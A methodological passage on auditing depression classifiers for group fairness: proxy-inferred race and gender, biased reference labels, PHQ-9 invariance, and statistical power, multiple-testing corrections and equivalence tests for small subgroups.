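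The direction of the mistakes also affects the measured gap. With 100 people in each group and 18 mislabeled in each direction, the gap is again 12.8 points. If all 36 mistakes instead put members of A into B, everyone labeled A is in fact from A and the gap is 14.7 points, even though the method is no more accurate overall. This fits a result in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*. Awasthi and Beutel (2021) found that it can be better for an attribute classifier's errors to fall as unevenly as possible across groups, which they call counterintuitive. They also found that a more accurate attribute classifier does not always give a better estimate of a model's bias.

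An auditor who knows a and b can reverse the calculation (12.8 / 0.64 = 20). A small sample of people who state their own race would be enough to estimate these shares. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn collects such a sample and combines it with BISG estimates. But the formula works only if the mislabeled people are typical of their true group, and often they are not.

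Xin and colleagues measured how much guessing people's race can distort a gap between groups. They guessed the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses, then compared the guesses with the race the voters had reported. Of the people labeled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. The method failed to label 35% of Black voters as Black. The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender. By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. If the mislabeled voters had been typical of their race, using guessed race should have reduced that gap to $1.71, but it came out at $3.42. The guess and the premium both depended partly on where a voter lived, so the Black voters mislabeled as White were not typical Black voters.

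Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain this effect in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) with an invented lender that approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighborhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. If an auditor assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighborhood, the estimated rates are 100% and 0%, and the estimated gap is 100 points instead of 40.

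Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly. Each resident of the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a person from A and 0.3 of a person from B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points here because approval doesn't depend on race within each neighborhood. In real mortgage data, assigning each person to a single race generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the confidence required to assign a race. The probability method tended to understate the gap. An auditor could report both figures, but the true gap may not lie between them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot determine a disparity, and recommends estimating the range of values that the data allow.

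### Inferring race from the text under test

Aguirre and colleagues audited depression classifiers on Twitter. Because anonymous posts don't include surnames or addresses, they inferred race and gender from the tweets, using models based on single words. In tests on other data, the race model was right 82.3% of the time and the gender model 83.3%.

This is circular, because the same words can affect both the group label and the depression score. In these datasets, women tended to use first-person pronouns more than men, whether or not they had depression. Frequent use of "I" is also a sign of depression. A man with depression who writes "I" constantly is therefore more likely both to be flagged and to be labeled a woman.

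In an extreme case, a classifier might flag 60 of 100 men with depression and 60 of 100 women with depression, and the gender model's only errors might be to label 18 of the flagged men as women. Sensitivity would then be 42/82, or 51%, for people labeled as men and 78/118, or 66%, for people labeled as women. The audit would show a 15-point gap even though the classifier's true sensitivity is 60% for both men and women.

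Aguirre and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They split each user's tweets at random, inferring race and gender from one half and depression from the other. A few unusual tweets can then no longer affect both results. But a person's habitual style appears in both halves, so a man who always writes "I" a lot would still cause the problem.
- They kept only users whose most probable group had a probability above 0.95. This removes many doubtful labels, but it also restricts the audit to people whose writing is typical of a group. Black users who write much as White users do will drop out or end up in the wrong group.
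- For 622 users whose names they could recover, they inferred race and gender from the name. This breaks the circle, since a name doesn't depend on what someone tweets, but it leaves a small sample and adds the name model's own errors.

Compared with the population the researchers expected, the two text-based methods produced too many White and female users, while the name-based method produced too few. The broad pattern of classifier performance was similar under all three methods, which is somewhat reassuring, but the group differences were largest with the high-confidence filter, the method used for the main results.

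These models have only two gender categories and four racial or ethnic categories, so they give every nonbinary or multiracial user a wrong or incomplete label, and changing the threshold cannot correct this.

### Age and income

An auditor also has to decide whether and where to divide age and income into groups. A cut at the median is common because it gives two equal groups, but it can hide a problem confined to one end of the range. For example, if a classifier's sensitivity is 50% for the poorest tenth of people with depression and 80% for everyone else, it would be 74% for the poorer half and 80% for the richer half. A 30-point shortfall would then look like 6 points.

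Keeping the exact value avoids this choice, but errors in the value can still bias the result. Suppose true ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, and a model's guesses scatter randomly around them with a standard deviation of 8 years. If the error in a depression score rose by 0.5 points per decade of true age, a regression on guessed age would give a rise of about 0.4 points per decade.

Income is harder to learn than age, so researchers often use neighborhood figures instead. Xin and colleagues used each ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate. Everyone in a ZIP code gets the same values, whatever they earn. If 30% of the people in each neighborhood-based income group belong in the other group by their own income, and everyone is typical of their true group, a 20-point gap between the true groups will appear as 8 points. Neighborhoods also differ in other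 ways, such as the number of clinics nearby, which could enlarge the gap instead. An audit that uses neighborhood income should describe its result as a gap between neighborhoods.

### Who counts as depressed

The reference label raises similar problems and is often documented less carefully. In 137 of the 201 studies that Bleuze reviewed, researchers used their own method of deciding who had a condition or didn't specify one. Only 17 studies stated that trained clinicians had provided the labels.

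Labels based on self-declared diagnoses miss people who have not been diagnosed or are unwilling to announce their diagnosis on social media. One widely used Reddit dataset counts users as depressed if they wrote "I was diagnosed with depression" but not if they wrote "I think I have depression". Its comparison group includes some people who posted in a depression forum without stating a diagnosis. If one of them is depressed and a classifier flags them, the audit may count that as a false positive. In the Twitter data that Aguirre and colleagues used, annotators removed statements that did not seem genuine, but nobody verified the diagnoses.

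A diagnosis can appear in a medical record without the person announcing it publicly, but the person still has to see a clinician who recognizes the condition. Aguirre and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression. If they are also less likely to be diagnosed, labels based on medical records and labels based on public announcements will both miss more of their cases.

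The PHQ-9 avoids this problem because everyone in a study can fill it in, whether or not they have seen a doctor. But its results can differ from a diagnosis based on clinical criteria. Of the two US surveys with conflicting results on whether depression is more common among White Americans, the one that found no significant difference used the PHQ-9. The other used the criteria for major depressive disorder in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. The surveys differed in other ways too, so the choice of label may explain only part of the conflict.

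### Whether the PHQ-9 works the same way in every group

A questionnaire item shows differential item functioning when equally depressed people from different groups tend to answer it differently. *Psychometric Limitations of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression Scale* provides the clearest example, from a study of adults with HIV who completed the 20-item CES-D. At the same overall level of symptoms, women were more likely than men to report crying, and White participants were more likely than Black participants to report feeling sad. A man and a woman who are equally depressed could therefore get different total scores.

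A common way to test for this is to model each answer as:

answer = τ + λ × depression + error

The loading λ is how strongly the answer rises with depression, and the intercept τ is the expected answer at the zero point of the depression scale. If an item's loading or intercept differs between groups, the same answer doesn't mean the same thing in both. If all the loadings and intercepts match across groups, the questionnaire has measurement invariance at the level needed to compare average scores.

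Most research has found that the PHQ-9 works similarly across racial and ethnic groups. Harry, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the differential item functioning of PHQ-9 items*, drew repeated samples of 1,000 patients from each of seven racial and ethnic groups in eight US health systems. All nine items showed statistically significant differences, but every difference was negligible by the researchers' standard. All the patients had a mental health or substance use diagnosis, so the result may not hold for people who have never sought help. An earlier study of 5,053 primary care patients, *Using the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 to measure depression* (2006), found differences in some items but concluded that the questionnaire measures a common concept of depression in Black, Chinese American, Latino and White patients. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic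 population in Europe* also found the questionnaire comparable across six ethnic groups in the Netherlands. That paper cites a smaller Dutch study that found it comparable for women but only partly comparable for men.

The evidence on gender is less consistent. *Anxiety and depression screening across diverse populations* (2025) compared 4,669 Black and 4,669 White US college students. Scores were comparable between Black and White students of the same gender, but men would often score lower than women with the same underlying level of depression. *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that the intercept of the sleep item differed between men and women in a national Korean sample. By contrast, *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found no differential item functioning by sex, age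 or country among 6,054 people in the UK, Ireland, Spain and Italy.

Symptom severity may explain some of this disagreement. A Peruvian study, *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)*, found the questionnaire comparable for men and women in the general population. It contrasts this with a finding from Dutch patients at high risk of depression, in whom sleep problems were more closely tied to depression among women, and loss of interest among men. The Peruvian researchers suggest that differences between men and women grow as symptoms get worse. If so, general-population surveys could miss differences among the people a screening tool is meant to find, because most people surveyed have few symptoms.

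The Korean study found comparable results below and above age 65, as did Kliem, Sachser and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9*, for Germans below and above the median age of 51. The item on thoughts of death or self-harm may be an exception. Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024), in *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, found that it performed differently across generations among 1,012 multiracial US adults, with younger people more likely to report such thoughts. Comparing two broad age bands could easily miss such a difference.

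Income has received less attention. The Peruvian study found no problem by socioeconomic status. Kliem and colleagues split income at the median and called comparability "likely, yet inconclusive". Lee and colleagues found that the loading of the suicidal-thoughts item differed by education.

Few studies have looked at several attributes at once. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* (Cintron) tests the PHQ-8 across groups defined by age, gender, education and race together. About 24% of the comparisons showed a difference, just under the 25% that researchers usually tolerate.

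These results make the PHQ-9 a better choice for most audits than a self-declared diagnosis, but they don't prove it is equally accurate for everyone. The tests estimate a person's depression from the same nine answers they are checking. If men understated every symptom to the same degree, they would appear less depressed, and no single item would stand out. Detecting that would require comparing PHQ-9 scores with clinical interviews separately for each group.

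Small shifts in scores can also matter at the cut-off. In the German sample, 6.1% of people scored 10 or more and 1.8% scored 9. If every score were one point too low, nearly a quarter of the people who should have reached the cut-off would have missed it.

### Equal errors against a skewed label

An audit can find no gap between groups even when the reference label misses more cases in one of them. In an invented example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 100 people in each group have depression. The label correctly identifies 90 of these women and 60 of these men, with no false positives. In each group, the classifier flags 80% of the people labeled as depressed and 10% of everyone else.

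| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 100 | 100 |
| Counted as depressed by the label | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged among those | 72 | 48 |
| Depressed but missed by the label | 10 | 40 |
| Flagged among those | 1 | 4 |
| Sensitivity measured against the label | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 73% | 52% |

The false positive rate against the label is 10% for both sexes, and the classifier satisfies equalized odds. Yet it misses 48 of the 100 men with depression and only 27 of the women. A classifier trained on the same label could easily behave this way, because 40 of the men with depression would be labeled healthy in its training data.

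The same label can make a fair classifier look unfair. Suppose another program flags 80% of people with depression and 10% of people without it, among both men and women. It would flag 32 of the 40 depressed men whom the label missed, and they would be counted as false alarms in the audit. The measured false positive rate would be 13% for men and 11% for women. An auditor who tried to close that gap would make the program worse at finding depressed men.

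Clinical interviews can provide a second reference label. If researchers interview even some of the participants, including people with low questionnaire scores, they can estimate how many cases the questionnaire misses in each group.

### How often studies report these details

Bleuze divided work on a classifier into five steps: choosing the problem, collecting the data, defining the outcome, developing the model, and planning for its use. Of the 201 studies, 164 raised some theme related to bias or clinical usefulness, but 77 of them did so at only one step. Just 41 (20.4%) did so at three or more steps, and 5 at all five. Data collection came up most often, in 107 studies. Outcome definition came up in 45, and 38 questioned whether their label was a valid sign of the condition. These counts are generous, because a sentence acknowledging a possible bias counted as much as an attempt to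 measure it.

Basic facts about participants are missing even more often. Only 43 studies gave any demographic information. Of these, 35 reported age, 32 reported sex or gender, and 11 reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. In 122 studies, the researchers didn't state how many people their data came from, so readers can't tell whether any group was large enough to audit.

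## How small groups hide gaps

A dataset of 2,000 people who have all filled in the PHQ-9 may still be too small to audit. If 13% of them belong to a minority and 10% of each group has depression, the dataset contains 174 people with depression from the majority but only 26 from the minority. Sensitivity is calculated only from people with depression, so each of those 26 accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the minority's sensitivity, and the other 234 people in the minority have no effect on it.

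### What 26 cases can show

Another sample of 26 people would give a somewhat different sensitivity. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give its formula for sensitivity, in which the only head count is the number of people with the condition. For the gap between two groups with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ cases of depression, the standard error is:

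SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁) / n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂) / n₂ )

If the true sensitivities are 80% in the majority and 65% in the minority, this gives:

SE = √( 0.80 × 0.20 / 174 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 26 ) = √( 0.00092 + 0.00875 ) = 0.098

The standard error is 9.8 percentage points, and the minority's term makes up about 90% of the sum under the root. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. An audit that measured the true gap of 15 points exactly would have an interval from −4 to 34 points, which includes both no gap and a very serious one.

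Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. At the usual 5% level, an observed gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 19 points here. If the true gap is 15 points, the audit would detect it only about a third of the time. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that the audit would detect with 80% power. Here it is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or about 28 points. The table shows how both figures change with the number of minority cases, keeping the majority at 174.

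| Minority cases | Minority members at a 10% base rate | Standard error of the gap | Minimum detectable gap | Power for a 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 15.4 points | 43 points | 16% |
| 26 | 260 | 9.8 points | 28 points | 33% |
| 50 | 500 | 7.4 points | 21 points | 53% |
| 117 | 1,170 | 5.4 points | 15 points | 80% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 4.3 points | 12 points | 94% |

Adding a million people from the majority would raise power only from 33% to 36%. The researchers could reach 80% with the fewest people by recruiting more of the minority, which would bring the total to 2,910. If they kept the original mix of groups, they would need about 6,750. Both totals are far larger than the 189 interviews in the widely used part of the DAIC.

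An audit of the same 2,000 people can detect much smaller gaps in the false positive rate, because 1,566 members of the majority and 234 of the minority don't have depression. If the false positive rate is around 20%, the minimum detectable gap is about 8 points. When an audit finds a significant gap in false positives but none in missed cases, the reason may just be that it included more people without depression than with it.

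Researchers can also choose sample sizes to estimate each group's error rates precisely, instead of to detect a gap between groups. Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide. By their formula, a sensitivity of 80% would require about 246 cases in each group, or about 2,460 people per group if 10% of them are cases.

A sample used to build a model can also be large enough overall but too small for a particular group. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, examined a model for acute kidney injury whose standard minimum sample size was 511 patients. Even with 795 patients, they expected the 95% interval around a patient's predicted risk to average 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients.

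An audit should report the minimum detectable gap beside each gap it measures. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, did this for simulated patients across 16 diseases, using the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 cases, which put the minimum detectable gap at 33 points, so the lack of significance is very weak evidence that error rates are equal across ages. A racial gap of 27 points, with about 9 cases in the smallest group, was significant for 11 diseases. A gap of 18.5 points by food security, with 123 cases in the smaller group, was significant for all 16.

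Their formula is conservative because it treats both groups as being the size of the smaller one and assumes a rate of 30% for both. For the example with 26 minority cases, it would give a minimum detectable gap of 36 points instead of 28.

### Choosing a test

The two-proportion z-test checks whether two groups have the same sensitivity by dividing the measured gap by its standard error. The power figures above are for this test with a separate variance for each group. A common version instead calculates the standard error from the two groups' combined sensitivity, which would raise the power in the example from 33% to about 42%. Both versions treat chance errors as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when there are few cases.

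The approximation can fail badly, as a Crohn's disease study shows. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* describes a model that predicts which patients will not respond to a drug. Its sensitivity was 0% for patients under 16, based on 2 non-responders, and 100% for patients aged 40 or over, based on 4. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for both figures, as if there were no uncertainty. For small samples, Whittle and colleagues suggest the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the counts. This gives a range of 0% to 71% for the younger patients and 45% to 100% for the older ones. The Crohn's disease study draws no conclusion about fairness from these groups.

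A permutation test avoids the normal approximation by shuffling the group labels. The model missed 2 of the 6 non-responders, and those 2 were the only ones in the younger group. There are 15 ways to choose which 2 of the 6 are labeled younger, and only one of them picks both misses. The p-value is therefore 1/15, or 0.067, so even the largest possible gap, 0% against 100%, isn't significant with so few people.

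A permutation test that shuffles everyone between two groups tests whether the groups are alike in every respect, including their base rates. It can therefore give a significant result when the groups have different base rates but the same sensitivity. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) simulated two groups of 200 people, with a classifier that missed 10% of cases in each. The condition affected 80% of one group and 20% of the other, or about 160 and 40 people. Shuffling all 400 people gave each group about 100 cases. The gap in miss rates varies less between groups with 100 cases each than between groups with 160 and 40, so the observed gap looked more unusual than it was. The test found a significant difference 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

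DiCiccio and colleagues corrected this by dividing every gap, real or shuffled, by its own standard error, which lowered the false alarm rate to 4.9%. An auditor interested only in sensitivity can also shuffle the group labels only among people with depression, which keeps the number of cases in each group the same.

The same correction matters for continuous attributes such as age. In another simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues, an attribute had no correlation with a model's errors, but the errors were much more spread out at low values of the attribute. An existing tool, FairTest, reported a significant correlation 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the corrected test.

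A bootstrap estimates how much a gap would vary between samples. It draws people at random from each group, with replacement, until each new group is as large as the original, and recalculates the gap. Repeating this thousands of times gives a confidence interval, and the method works for almost any measure, including F1. But the simplest version produced false alarms 11% of the time in the simulation with 160 and 40 cases. A bootstrap also can't make up for missing data: if a classifier happened to catch all 26 minority cases, every bootstrap sample would show a sensitivity of 100%, and the interval would have no width.

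For correlations between predicted and actual scores, the usual test relies on Fisher's z-transformation, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

The difference between two groups' z values has a standard error of √( 1/(N₁ − 3) + 1/(N₂ − 3) ), where N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of people in each group, with or without depression. With 1,740 and 260 people, the standard error is 0.067. If the correlation is 0.69 in the majority, the audit would have 80% power to detect a minority correlation of 0.58 or lower. This test can work well in a dataset that has too few cases to compare sensitivity. However, a lower correlation doesn't always mean larger errors, because the correlation also depends on how much the group's scores vary. The formula also assumes roughly normal scores, but PHQ-9 scores in the general population cluster near zero.

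Other methods make weaker assumptions but need more data. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) used Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its true value and doesn't rely on a normal approximation. He considered a program that identifies whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that match gender stereotypes. He calculated that showing this bias with 95% confidence would take 11,903 examples, 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, the largest dataset for the purpose at the time.

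That figure is very conservative because it assumes the largest possible variance. Under the ordinary formula, with equal-sized groups and error rates near 50%, a measured gap of 5 points would be significant with about 1,540 examples. About 3,140 examples, slightly fewer than the 3,160 in WinoBias, would give 80% power to detect a true gap of that size. In Ethayarajh's own trial on another dataset, his 95% intervals contained the true value every time, even with 100 examples, which suggests that they were wider than necessary. He is still right that a measured gap of zero in a small sample does not show that there is no gap.

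The choice of test can affect power as much as a modest change in sample size. *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests for a difference in average loss, a measure of prediction error, among 500 simulated people. A fluctuation test kept high power even when the minority made up 20% of the sample, while a permutation test had low power whatever the minority's share. But both tests used the errors of all 100 people in that minority. A comparison of sensitivity would use only those who had the condition, or 10 people at a base rate of 10%.

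### Resampling people and retraining models

Machine learning researchers often train a model many times, with different random seeds or different samples of the training data, and report the average gap with an interval. This interval reflects variation from training but omits variation from who was in the test set, which is usually the larger source of uncertainty for a small group.

For example, researchers might train 100 versions of a classifier and test each on the same 174 majority cases and 26 minority cases of depression. If the gap averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 4 points across versions, the standard error of the average is 4/√100, or 0.4 points. The 95% interval would run from about 9.2 to 10.8 points, and with 1,000 versions it would be even narrower. But the researchers have tested only 26 minority members with depression, and a different 26 could easily change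 the gap by 10 points or more. The interval is valid for the average gap among the people tested but far too narrow for a claim about the minority as a whole.

Repeated random splits of one dataset into training and test sets have a similar problem. If each test set contains a third of the data, any two of them share about a third of their people, so 20 splits don't amount to 20 independent studies. The conclusion can also change from split to split. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) repeated an audit of a model trained on the COMPAS data with 20 random splits, comparing how often the model gave each group a favorable prediction. For one small group, a rule that treats any gap above 10 points as unfair would have found a violation in about half of the splits. Their own test, which accounts for group size, found no significant gap in any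 of them.

To generalize to new people, an auditor has to resample people. If there are 100 trained versions of a model, the auditor can calculate the share of versions that flag each person, then bootstrap the people using those shares. The resulting interval applies to the average gap across versions. If a clinic will use one fixed model, the auditor can bootstrap that model's predictions without retraining it. To learn how the gap might vary for a newly trained model tested on new people, the auditor has to resample both the training set and the test set.

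The auditor should also resample whole people rather than single records. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared sensitivity by race in hospital data using 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other, but these came from only 38 and 24 patients. Counting records can exaggerate the sample size much more in social media data, where 26 users may have written thousands of posts but still provide only 26 cases if the label is a diagnosis for each user.

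When a gap is close to the auditor's limit, trivial changes can reverse the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* re-ran identical models with different numerical settings and checked whether each gap was above or below 5 points. Under one group of settings, 6 of the 17 verdicts on gaps whose sampling interval included 5 points changed, and none of the other 43 did.

### Why measured gaps are often too large

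Small samples can hide a real gap, exaggerate it, or produce one where none exists. If the classifier in the example had a true sensitivity of 80% in both groups, the measured gap would still average about 7 points, ignoring its sign. The problem grows when an audit reports the difference between the best and worst of several groups. With six groups of 26 cases each, all with a true sensitivity of 80%, that difference would average about 20 points, and with ten such groups it would average about 24.

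Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest values. All six overstated the true differences on average in their simulations. For the variance between groups, they derived the size of the error exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

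The last term is largest when some groups are small. An audit that divides age into eight bands and gender into two will therefore tend to report a larger gap for age than for gender, even if the classifier works equally well for everyone.

Subtracting the estimated average squared standard error once isn't enough to correct a bootstrap interval, because chance affects bootstrap samples twice, first in the original choice of people and again in the resampling. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much. They tested this "double-corrected" estimate on 100 simulated groups of 50 people with identical true performance, so the true variance was zero. In 1,000 simulations, 95% bootstrap intervals with no correction or a single correction never contained zero. With the double correction, 99.7% of intervals did.

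The correction can change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in sensitivity between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test data and the smallest age group 0.1%. A corrected variance is a better estimate of the overall differences between groups, but it doesn't identify which group the classifier serves worst, so an audit still has to report each group's sensitivity and interval.

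Publishing only significant results also exaggerates gaps. In the audit with 26 minority cases, a measured gap is significant only if it exceeds about 19 points. If the true gap is 15 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it, and the average significant result would be about 26 points. Readers would think the classifier is much worse for the minority than it is. A second study of the same size would probably find no significant gap, and might seem to refute the first even though the gap is real.

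### Many groups and many tests

A combination of attributes can put people at a disadvantage, so an auditor may want to look at intersectional groups such as older Black women. But the number of cases in each group falls quickly as attributes are combined. Two genders, four racial groups, three age bands and two income levels make 48 groups, so the 200 people with depression in the example would average about four per group.

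Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, shows that this problem persists in much larger datasets. The study compared the accuracy of two models for predicting deaths in intensive care within each of 158 groups, using about 50,650 test admissions. This is a different question from whether one model has unequal errors, but the loss of statistical power is similar. Of the groups defined by one attribute, 75% were large enough for adequate power, compared with 31% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three. Heart patients aged 80 or over scored highest on the study's index of vulnerability, but that group was too small for adequate power. The ranking of groups was also unstable, because scores in the test data had almost no correlation (0.03) with the differences in accuracy between the two models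 in a separate part of the data.

Some groups are too small to show a disparity of any size, which Ferrara and colleagues call a "resolution limit". If a classifier flags 10% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members for zero flags to be statistically significant. For small groups, they replace the normal approximation with a Bayesian interval, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. This interval is more reliable but still wide. In Roy and colleagues' audit, the smallest group defined by race and insurance had about 3 cases, and its minimum detectable gap was 102 percentage points, above the maximum possible gap of 100.

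Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a classifier is equally accurate for everyone, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant gap. Very small groups can show large gaps by chance. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% has a 0.8% chance of missing every case in a group with three cases. Across 48 such groups, the chance of this happening at least once is 32%.

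There are several ways to correct for this:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of ten tests has to reach 0.5%. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but in the example it would cut the power to detect the 15-point gap from 33% to about 10%.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roy and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps reported as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/m, the second with 2 × 5%/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. With p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.014, 0.20 and 0.60, it accepts three, while Bonferroni accepts only one.
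- The Romano–Wolf procedure, which Adu Bonsu used, limits the chance of any false alarm but estimates from bootstrap samples how the tests are related. This can preserve more power than Bonferroni when groups overlap, as "women" and "women over 65" do.

Newer methods can test whether gaps between several groups exceed a set limit. In simulations with two groups, the method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) kept the rate of false flags below 5% and reliably detected gaps well above the limit.

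The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure often makes more sense than Bonferroni for screening, because a false alarm in an audit usually leads to more data collection, while a missed gap leaves people without help. Neither correction works if the auditor tries many groupings but counts only those in the final report. The auditor should choose the groups and the main measure before seeing the results, and label anything found later as a lead to check in new data.

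### The cost of merging small groups

Merging small groups gives an auditor more cases and fewer tests, but it measures the groups' combined error rate instead of each group's own. Suppose one minority has 10 people with depression and a sensitivity of 50%, while another has 40 and a sensitivity of 85%. The merged group has a sensitivity of 78%, only 2 points below a majority at 80%. With a larger sample, the auditor could estimate that 2-point gap more precisely, but the merged result still would not reveal that the classifier misses half of the cases in the first minority.

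Merging small groups may still not provide enough statistical power. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) audited a program that helps US health insurers decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Their audit used 7,166 cases reviewed by nurses, but they could identify a patient's race only when the clinical documents mentioned it. Even after they combined all patients who weren't White into one group, the racial comparison was underpowered. They called the result inconclusive and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equality, which would require an equivalence test.

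Leaving small groups out of a test is worse than merging them. Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalize people in those groups, since nobody checks how well the model works for them. An auditor who has to merge groups for a test can still publish the separate counts, such as 5 of 10 cases caught in one minority group and 34 of 40 in the other. Later researchers can add each group's counts to their own, which they can't do with a single figure for everyone outside the majority.

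## What it takes to show that no meaningful gap exists

An audit that finds no significant gap has not shown that a classifier works equally well for every group. In the earlier example with 26 minority cases, a significance test would miss a true 15-point gap in sensitivity about two times in three. If "not significant" counted as a pass, a developer could improve the odds of passing by testing fewer people.

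In a significance test, researchers assume that there is no gap and check for evidence against that assumption. A claim of equality needs the opposite burden of proof, so it calls for an equivalence test, in which they assume that the gap is too large to accept and reject that assumption only if there is good evidence that the gap is smaller.

### The steps of an equivalence test

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor fixes a tolerance, δ. Gaps smaller than δ are too small to matter for the tool's purpose.
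2. The auditor measures the gap and calculates its confidence interval.
3. The auditor accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ.

In three hypothetical audits, each with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the measured sensitivity is 80% in one group and 74% in the other.

| Cases in each group | Observed gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 points | −5.6 to 17.6 | Undecided |
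| 500 | 6 points | 0.8 to 11.2 | Gap, possibly above the tolerance |
| 2,000 | 6 points | 3.4 to 8.6 | Equivalent |

The smallest audit is compatible with no gap and with a gap well above the 10-point tolerance. With 500 cases in each group, the interval excludes zero, so there is probably a real gap, but it could be slightly more than 10 points. The largest audit also shows a real gap, but one below 10 points. "Equivalent" therefore means that the gap is small enough for the purpose, and a reader who thinks 6 points is too much would be objecting to the tolerance.

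To show that a gap exceeds the tolerance of 10 points, the whole confidence interval must lie above 10. With 500 cases in each group, the observed gap would have to be at least about 15.5 points. An observed gap of 6 points could not show this at any sample size.

The standard test uses a 90% interval, which keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at or below 5%. A 95% interval halves that risk but requires more people. If both groups have a true sensitivity of 80%, an audit using 95% intervals needs about 340 cases per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 percentage points, and about 1,350 per group to have the same chance of showing it within 5. The audit with 174 majority and 26 minority cases was too small to show equivalence within either margin. Even if it had measured a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference would have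 run from −16.5 to 16.5 points.

Some tests allow a tolerance but still put the burden of proof on whoever claims there is a gap. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) assumes that the gap is within a limit fixed in advance and tests whether it exceeds that limit. This suits a regulator who needs solid evidence before accusing a developer. But a small audit will rarely detect a violation even if one exists, so a developer can't use the failure to find one as evidence of equality.

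### An audit with a stated tolerance

The audit of Anterior's insurance-authorization program shows how to present such results. The program recommends either approving a treatment or sending the request to a human reviewer. Selvaraj and colleagues counted an error whenever its recommendation differed from a nurse's decision, and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They required at least 80% power to detect a gap of that size before concluding that there was no meaningful gap.

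| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 3,961 and 2,544 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points | 100% |
| Ages 22–50 and 51+ | 2,241 and 4,545 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points | 100% |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 358 and 1,571 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 points | 88% |
| Non-White and White | 164 and 757 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 points | 51% |

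All four intervals are within the tolerance, including the one for race, but Selvaraj and colleagues called the racial result inconclusive because of its low power. The interval already reflects the sample size, so the power requirement is an extra precaution. It was sensible here because the non-White error rate is based on about 11 errors, and the clinical documents gave usable information on race for only 13% of the patients.

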